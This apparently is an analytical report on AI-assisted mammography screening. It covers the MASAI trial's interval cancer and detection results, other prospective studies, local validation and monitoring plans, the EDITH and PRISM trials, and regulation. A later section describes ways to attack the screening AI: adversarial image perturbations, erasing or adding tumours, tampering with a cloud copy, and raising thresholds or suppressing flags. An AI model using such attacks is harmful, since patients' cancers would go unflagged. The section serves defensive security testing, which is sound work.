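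The interval cancer rate also depends on the time between screens. The Swedish programme invites women under 55 every 18 months and older women every two years, so its rate should be lower than in a British service that screens every three years. The rate excludes cancers that readers miss at one screen and find at the next, even if the delay harmed the woman.

### The results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported detection and workload. The table combines results from both papers. The published interval cancer rates, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, correspond to 82 and 93 cancers.

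| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. In the British comparison by Kelly and colleagues, Google's software alone raised roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it flagged. Much of that difference is probably because radiologists decided which women to recall in MASAI.

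The human readers in the control group were not unusually poor at detecting cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme, which also used double reading, detected 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

Lång and colleagues estimate that the 36,886 readings avoided up to the interim analysis would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 examinations an hour. The trial didn't measure the time saved.

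MASAI compared two ways of organising mammogram reading, so it did not measure the sensitivity of the software alone. It also can't separate the effects of the software's scores, its marks on the images and the instruction to recall the highest-scoring women.

### The reported 12% fall

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, taking into account the saving in workload. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would be about 35 more per 100,000 women.

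The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. A standard approximation reproduces this interval from the counts:

ln(0.88) ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)

On the log scale, the interval is −0.13 ± 0.30, which converts to a ratio between 0.65 and 1.18. The upper end is below the non-inferiority limit of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. But the interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no difference. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

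The trial only just met its margin of 1.20. With so few interval cancers, the AI group's observed rate had to be about 10% below the control group's for the upper end of the confidence interval to fall under 1.20. By the same approximation, the trial would have missed the margin if the AI group had had two more interval cancers.

Many news reports presented the observed difference as an established benefit. The Straits Times, in *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, reported that the interval cancer rate was about 12% lower without mentioning that this could be due to chance. Live Science wrote that AI had reduced interval cancers and had improved outcomes for breast cancer patients for the first time. The trial did not establish either claim. HealthDay (2026) correctly described the rate as noninferior.

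The distinction also matters for cost-effectiveness. The Straits Times cites Norwegian modelling in which AI could be cost-effective if it prevented even a small share of missed cancers. It reports that the fall in the Swedish trial exceeded that benchmark. However, the true fall could be zero, so the benchmark may not have been met. A full economic analysis was still under way.

The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer that were of a subtype other than luminal A, which usually grows slowly (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive. Even the last difference, which is the largest, could be due to chance, since the same approximation gives a ratio of 0.73 with an interval of 0.49 to 1.08.

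The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Sensitivity here is screen-detected cancers divided by screen-detected plus interval cancers, or 338 of 420 in the AI group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the rise therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and would have occurred even if those cancers were harmless.

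Automation bias may also have affected the radiologists without much changing the overall result. They may have missed more of the cancers that the software scored low but caught more of those it marked, so that the two effects roughly cancelled. Still, the trial makes a large net harm unlikely under its conditions.

### Were the extra cancers harmless?

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman goes through treatment that doesn't help her, and neither she nor her doctor can tell that it was unnecessary.

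Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of growing cancers, so if the 76 would all otherwise have surfaced before the next screen, the AI group would have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, a difference unlikely to be due entirely to chance. Some of these would probably have been found at the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm.

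The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, still confined to the milk ducts or lobules where they began. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, but found 12 more of the highest grade. Lång and colleagues contrast this kind of result with that of older detection software, which in one study raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% without finding more invasive ones.

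The extra invasive cancers are harder to interpret. Most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes to suggest clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast. The increase of 21 in cancers other than luminal A is better evidence of benefit, since those cancers are more likely to be dangerous.

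Following both groups through later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis. If AI mainly found cancers earlier, later screens should find the corresponding cancers in the control group, and the two totals should converge. A gap that persisted for many years would point to overdiagnosis. This comparison gets harder if the programme starts using AI for everyone, because AI would then detect extra cancers in the control group too. Sánchez points out that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or mortality as an endpoint.

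### Other prospective studies

Few other studies have tested AI on patients as they were being screened. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies, of which only four were prospective or randomised. The table compares MASAI with the other main prospective studies, including two from 2026 in Scotland and London.

| Study | Design and size | Role of the AI | Main result | Equipment |
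|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised, 105,915 women analysed | Assigns one or two readers and marks findings | Non-inferior interval cancer rate, 29% more cancers detected | Transpara, one GE model |
| PRAIM, Germany | Observational, 461,818 women | Tags normal cases and warns of possible misses | 17.6% more cancers detected, similar recall rate | Vara, machines from five manufacturers |
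| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Paired readings of the same women, more than 55,000 | Replaces one of two readers | 261 cancers against 250, non-inferior | Lunit software |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Multicentre cohort | Supports a single reader | 5.70 cancers per 1,000 against 5.01, similar recall rate | Computer-aided detection software |
| GEMINI, Scotland | Prospective, 10,889 women | Extra check after double reading | 11 more cancers found | Mia |
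| London silent run | 9,266 cases at 12 sites | Runs without affecting care | Recall threshold had to be raised | Google's system |

The detection figures aren't directly comparable because the AI had a different role in each study and the standard of care differed. The comparison was with one unaided radiologist in South Korea and with two in Sweden and Germany.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives ScreenTrustCAD's counts, which compare one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. Ciurescu and colleagues report that AI alone was also non-inferior for detection, finding 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04). AuntMinnie reports that replacing one radiologist with AI reduced false positives overall.

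PRAIM is by far the largest of these studies and covers the widest range of machines, but it was not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, so the two groups differed. The software tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

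The researchers adjusted for the software's prediction and for which radiologists had read each case. This changed the results a great deal.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, the AI group had about 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. Adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and removed the rise in recalls. Some adjustment was clearly necessary. A check with a placebo in place of the AI showed almost no false effect (0.8%), but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a sizeable bias.

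PRAIM also raises a stronger concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, the usual form of in situ cancer, rose by 67.6%, while the 7.8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues reported detection and recall, which can't show whether detecting the additional cancers prevented interval cancers.

In the study, radiologists and the software each caught some cancers that the other had missed. An alert appeared when a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The second reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Those 20 cancers would have gone undetected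 at that screen if the clinics had let the software clear normal cases on its own.

Ciurescu and colleagues treat MASAI as the main reference point for this evidence because the non-randomised studies are open to confounding. Pooling five of those studies gave a 22% rise in detection, with a narrow interval (8% to 37%) that doesn't rule out bias. MASAI found a 29% rise, which suggests that the effect in the non-randomised studies isn't due to bias alone.

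### What MASAI could not test

All the radiologists worked at one centre, and all the images came from one model of mammography machine, the GE Senographe Pristina. Mackenzie and colleagues found in Britain that the same model can produce different images at different clinics because they run different versions of its software.

Lång and colleagues acknowledge that image processing affects AI, but expect it to matter less than differences between radiologists. The Aberdeen upgrade is a reason to doubt this, because it affected Mia far more than the human readers. In a system like MASAI's, a rise in scores would mostly add reading time. If scores fell, some cancers would be read by one radiologist instead of two, and the AI would no longer mark those that dropped below 8.

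The AI product has also changed since the trial. Larsen and colleagues found in Norway that Transpara 2.1 scores some cancers differently from the version used in the trial. The MASAI researchers planned to keep the trial's mammograms to run newer versions on them. This would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The one radiologist with less than two years' experience could not read alone in the AI group. A service with many new readers might not match the Swedish results, because the sham AI in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues easily misled inexperienced radiologists.

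The trial used two-dimensional mammograms. Yao and Chae describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which similar triage of three-dimensional mammograms could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. England's EDITH trial includes a triage arm, which will test the approach in another country's screening programme.

MASAI did not include tampered images, so its interval cancer rate does not show how many cancers the same arrangement would miss if an attacker lowered the scores or erased the tumours.

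## What prospective validation should establish

The MASAI trial's result may not hold for a screening service that uses a different AI product or different mammography machines, so the service has to run some checks itself. It can finish some of them in weeks, before the software affects anyone, but others take years, and the service will already be relying on the software when it gets those results.

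### Checks before launch

The service should begin with a silent deployment on its own machines to set the threshold for flagging women. This would catch a threshold that suits other clinics' images but not the local ones, as happened in Aberdeen and probably in London. If the software is meant to flag about 6% of women, a sample of roughly 2,200 gives its actual rate to within one percentage point, which takes about a month at 500 screens a week. A service with five machines would need about five months to measure each machine's rate as precisely, but two weeks would usually be enough to notice that one machine's rate had doubled.

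A silent run of this length includes few cancers. The service should therefore also run the software on stored mammograms with known outcomes, from the same machines and software versions. This would catch a loss of accuracy that changing the threshold cannot repair. Reporting results separately for each machine would also help expose a shortcut that works only when images from several machines are mixed.

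The service also needs to know what happens when the software can't score an examination. In MASAI, the software failed to score just under 1% of the examinations in the AI group at the interim analysis. In London, Kelly and colleagues excluded almost 15% of cases, for reasons such as implants or missing views. A service that had cut its staff because it assumed software could replace most second readings might have too few readers. A week's outage would leave it with up to 500 extra readings, or ten hours' work at the Swedish rate of 50 an hour. The service could manage that if its second readers still worked there, which it could check by rehearsing an outage.

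A more dangerous failure is a normal-looking score for an image that the software couldn't process properly. Staff can test for this by submitting blank, cropped and badly blurred images and checking that each produces an error message instead of a score.

### Radiologists, interval cancers and harms

Tests of the software alone can't detect automation bias, and its effect may depend on how many people read each mammogram. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, an Australian simulation by Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, found that automation bias worsened results where several people read each mammogram but improved them for single readers. American results may therefore not apply in Britain, or vice versa.

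A randomised trial of radiologists and software working together measures the net effect, including the cancers that radiologists miss because the software did not mark them. It won't show how readers respond to any particular kind of AI error, because such errors are rare. To study those responses, a screening service could insert old mammograms with known cancers that the software missed into ordinary reading sessions, and compare readers who see the software's output with readers who don't.

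Interval cancers would show whether the programme is missing more dangerous tumours. To measure harms separately, including overdiagnosis, a trial should report biopsies in women without cancer, the grade of the cancers found, and the number of cancers found at the next screen.

Reporting results separately by machine, software version and patient group would reveal failures that don't show in the average, but it requires far more data. Kelly and colleagues estimated that a firm answer for one group requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. A service that screens 500 women a week finds about four cancers, so it would take at least seven years to find 150 in a group that makes up a tenth of the women.

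### How quickly a failure shows

After launch, the service has to notice changes, and some are much easier to see than others. A standard formula gives the number of observations needed to tell a new rate, p₁, from the usual rate, p₀:

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The calculation assumes a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a recall rate that rises from 4% to 5%, the numerator is (0.384 + 0.183)², or 0.32. Dividing by 0.01² gives a sample size of about 3,200 women.

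| Change | Observations needed | Time at 500 screens a week |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 4% to 12% | About 70 women | Within a week |
| Recall rate rises from 4% to 5% | 3,200 women | 6 to 7 weeks |
| AI flags 80% of known cancers instead of 90% | 86 cancers | 5 months |
| AI flags 85% of known cancers instead of 90% | 316 cancers | 18 months |
| Programme finds 7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 8 | 60,000 women | 2.3 years |

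In the first row, the service would expect 20 recalls in a week and get 60, a difference that is obvious without statistical analysis. The third and fourth rows are optimistic for a service in which the AI has replaced a reader, because some of the cancers the AI misses will no longer be found at that screen. Those cancers drop out of the calculation, which makes the software look better than it is.

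Staff need to agree beforehand on what will make them stop. A simple trigger would be 34 or more recalls in a week, about three standard deviations above the usual 20. That would happen by chance about once in nine years. A recall rate of 12% would set off the trigger almost immediately, but a rate of 5% would take about five months on average to do so.

Staff can detect small changes sooner by keeping a running total. Each week, they add the number of recalls above 22.5 or subtract the shortfall, never letting the total fall below zero. The total tends to fall back to zero at the usual recall rate but rises by an average of 2.5 a week at 5%. An alarm set at 15 would detect that change in about seven weeks, with a false alarm every few years.

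The service also needs a lower limit on the recall rate, because a falling rate may mean missed cancers. The written plan should name the person who can switch the software off and make ordinary double reading the automatic fallback. Otherwise, staff may spend weeks debating whether the alarm is real while the software stays in use.

Pooling data nationally would help most with checking sensitivity. The English programme finds about 370 cancers a week, so if every service used the same software, 86 cancers would accumulate in under two days. But Mackenzie and colleagues found 36 combinations of machine model and workstation software in Britain. If the cancers were split evenly among them, each combination would accumulate about ten a week, and the same check would take two months.

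### Why interval cancers can't be counted for every version

Suppose a trial wants an 80% chance of showing that AI causes no more than 20% extra interval cancers, when in truth it makes no difference. It needs about 470 interval cancers in each arm:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.2)² = 472

MASAI met the same margin with 175 interval cancers in total, but only because its AI group happened to have fewer than the control group. At the British rate of about 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years, each arm would need about 162,000 women to have 470 interval cancers.

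Repeating that for all 36 combinations would require 11.7 million women, more than five years of English screening. Testing four AI products this way would take almost 22 years. Each result would also arrive at least three years after the last woman's screen, and the manufacturer might have withdrawn the tested version by then.

A more realistic approach is to count interval cancers once, in a large trial of the arrangement, and then check that each new version of the AI scores known cancers and normal mammograms much as the trial version did. This assumes that similar scores lead to similar outcomes. The assumption is weakest for individual cancers whose scores drop while the average improves, as Larsen and colleagues found with Transpara. Reviewing those cases one by one is tedious, but it requires hundreds of stored cancer cases rather than hundreds of thousands of women.

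### Why no trial covers an attack

A trial estimates the average error on images that arrive in the ordinary course of screening. An attacker looks for the largest error they can cause with the changes available to them. If L(x) is the error on image x, and δ is a change the attacker can make, the two quantities are

trial: average of L(x)  attacker: maximum over δ of L(x + δ)

A model's average error puts no useful limit on its maximum error. In the earlier example of a linear model, an attack moved the log-odds of cancer a thousand times as far as random noise of the same size typically did. An ordinary image would have to deviate by a thousand standard deviations to have the same effect. No trial, however large, would include such an image, so a flawless result in 660,000 ordinary women would be no evidence that the attack fails.

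Even an attack during the trial might not show in its results. If someone erased tumours from the files before a human or the software read them, interval cancers would rise in both arms, and the ratio between the arms would hardly change.

Security testing therefore has to be a separate exercise, in which testers try to make the system fail. They should begin with a written threat model and test different levels of access, including the worst case, where the attacker has the software's weights. For perturbations, they should measure the sensitivity that remains under the strongest attack they can devise. For added and erased tumours, radiologists should also diagnose the altered images, to show whether a human reader offers any protection.

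Testers should also try attacking the software's settings without altering any images. Anyone who can raise the recall threshold can make the software miss nearly every cancer, without knowing anything about neural networks. Monitoring would probably catch this within days, because the software would flag almost no mammograms, but it would not catch someone who targeted a few women. Suppressing one flagged cancer in ten would lower the software's sensitivity from 90% to 81%, which would take months to notice, and a single altered mammogram would never show up in the statistics.

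Image authentication covers that gap, at least for changes made after the scanner has signed the file. England's new trial shows where checks would be needed. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the mammograms go to a cloud service run by the company CIMAR, which deletes them within 30 days and already works for the NHS lung screening programme. If an attacker altered only the cloud copy, the software would read the altered image while the radiologist read the original, and comparing the two files' digital fingerprints would reveal the change. If the attacker altered the hospital's file before it was sent, the copies would match, and only a signature from the scanner would reveal the change. The software's result also needs protection on its way back.

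This testing can find attacks that work, but it can't rule out others. If testers find no successful attack, their report should therefore say what they tried and for how long, and testing has to continue after launch.

### England's EDITH trial

Recruitment to the new trial began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* confirms that this is the EDITH trial, which ministers announced in 2025. The plan is still to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. The stated cost is now £10 million, compared with £11 million in the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025). Enrolment started about six months later than planned.

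The trial randomises clinic days, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day gets the same kind of reading. The ISRCTN entry describes three equal groups. The control group gets ordinary double reading. In the second group, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI scores the mammogram first, and the score determines whether one or two people read it. The most suspicious cases in this group always go to arbitration. Human readers make every recall decision.

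Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random. The researchers tested four systems for accuracy beforehand, but neither the registry entry nor NHS England's announcement names them. Towards the end of the trial, a side study will run the competing systems on its stored mammograms to see which works best with each manufacturer's machines. This matters because the main trial can't reliably compare four products across 30 centres. Each product has only seven or eight centres, which may differ in other ways.

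During the set-up phase at each centre, two people read each mammogram as usual. The AI may read it too, but the phase is not fully silent, because the readers may consider the AI's result before deciding on a recall. The University of Warwick says this lets readers get used to the AI. However, unless the centres record a human decision before showing the AI's, they cannot cleanly compare the AI with readers it hasn't influenced, and that comparison revealed the problems in Aberdeen and London.

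The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, but the registry entry defines the null hypothesis as any difference smaller than that. If this is meant literally, an arm would have to detect about 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women to succeed, and MASAI's final gain of 1.4 would fall short. The wording may be imprecise, and the analysis plan should state the intended hypothesis before anyone sees the results.

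With 220,000 women in each arm, EDITH should record about 640 interval cancers per arm if British rates hold. That would be enough to estimate the ratio of interval cancers between two arms to within about 11% either way, which is much more precise than MASAI's result. The main analysis comes first, and the interval cancer analysis can't be done until every woman has had another screen or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment lasts three years, the interval cancer analysis will come in 2032 or later.

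### The American PRISM trial

In the United States, the usual comparison is with one radiologist, and PRISM tests AI against that standard. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes the plan. PRISM uses Transpara, the product used in MASAI, through a platform from Aidoc, and a radiologist makes the final decision in every case. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) sets out the protocol, which an independent safety monitoring board approved in August 2025.

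FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* describes a trial of about 400,000 examinations at six health systems. A computer randomly switches the AI on or off for each examination soon after the radiographer takes the images, so radiologists can't steer difficult cases towards the AI. Each radiologist will read many examinations with the AI and many without it, and the researchers will track how performance changes as radiologists get used to the software.

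In this design, a radiologist who becomes less vigilant through using AI may also be less vigilant when reading without it, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. EDITH has the same problem if its readers work in all three groups.

PRISM's main outcomes are also detection and recall. It counts a cancer as detected if the radiologist recommended a biopsy and the diagnosis came within 90 days of the screen, according to Syfrah (2025), a site that reproduces trial registrations. The site lists March 2028 as the expected end of data collection for these outcomes and March 2030 as the expected end of the whole study. The mammograms are three-dimensional and follow-up lasts a year, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography*. The trial may assign a woman to the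 other group when she returns in the second year, so follow-up beyond a year would no longer compare AI with no AI.

| What to establish | EDITH | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Local threshold | Set-up phase, not fully silent | Not a stated aim |
| Radiologist and AI together | Two arrangements against double reading | Against one unaided radiologist |
| Interval cancers | At three years or the next screen | Within one year |
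| Machine, software version, patient group | AI product, machine and patient group, but not machine software version | Patient, examination and radiologist characteristics |
| AI gives no result | Counts failures and keeps those women in their group | Not a stated aim |
| Monitoring and stopping | Aims to develop a method for national use | Safety board for the trial itself |
| Attacks | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |

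EDITH covers most of the list. Its registry entry gives no trigger for switching off a centre's AI, though the full protocol may contain one.

### What regulators require in late 2026

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. To sell such a device, the maker must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to evade a model among the risks, but neither the law nor the guidance sets a minimum sensitivity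 under attack.

Under Section 515C of the same Act, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they might do. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This process suits a new version of the AI reader, but it does little about the Aberdeen problem, where a different company changed the X-ray machine.

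In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage information security risks, state what protection a hospital's network needs, and monitor the product after sale. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate. AI readers count as high-risk if they need outside certification as medical devices.

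Those duties don't apply to AI readers yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. An AI reader on sale before then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rules may still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the direct application of these requirements.

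Britain separates permission to sell a device from the decision to use it in screening. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* reports that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, does not recommend AI in the NHS breast programme because the evidence is too limited and weak. That account was written before the EDITH trial began, but NHS England still describes the trial as a way to gather the missing evidence.

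### Whether to wait for the results

The first argument for moving faster is staffing. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists said in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, and that the workforce has grown by only 2% on average over the past five years. Fiona Gilbert, one of EDITH's leaders, told NDTV that the number of imaging examinations is rising by about 8% a year. If both trends continue, double reading will become harder to staff regardless of the trial results.

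Waiting may also delay some women's diagnoses. If MASAI's gain applied to the 2.15 million women screened in England each year, AI would find about 3,000 more cancers a year, and GEMINI's gain would mean about 2,200 more. The delay will harm some of these women. But the gain in the arbitration study by Warren and colleagues would mean only about 450 more, and could be zero. Some of the extra cancers would also be harmless.

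Interval cancers are a better guide, and the evidence on them is consistent with either benefit or harm. Applied to the same number of women, MASAI's confidence interval ranges from about 1,300 fewer interval cancers a year to about 700 more.

The history of computer-aided detection, earlier software that marked suspicious areas, supports the argument for waiting. American clinics adopted the software before large trials had tested it, and the National Cancer Institute says that researchers later linked it to lower accuracy, more harm to patients and higher costs. Current AI readers are much better, and MASAI is stronger evidence than the older software had at that stage, but the older software also looked promising before clinics used it.

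Politicians have sometimes written as if the trial had already succeeded. The Department of Health and Social Care announced in 2025 that the technology "enables just one" specialist to do the work of two safely. NHS England was more careful in 2026, saying that the trial will test whether this is true.

The AI's risks and benefits depend on what it would replace. As an extra check after two human readers, it can add false alarms and arbitration work, but it can't easily make the programme miss a cancer it would otherwise have found. A service with a good silent run and a working stop rule could reasonably start using it that way now, though this wouldn't ease the shortage. The University of Glasgow reports that GEMINI's main arrangement could cut workload by up to 31%, but that would require the software to take over human readings.

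England has good reason to wait for at least EDITH's first results before adopting AI for that use. A service can switch off an extra check in an afternoon, but it can't quickly rehire second readers who have retired or moved to other work, or train new ones. In the meantime, two-thirds of the women in EDITH, hundreds of thousands in all, will have AI-assisted reading, with a control group to show whether it helps them.
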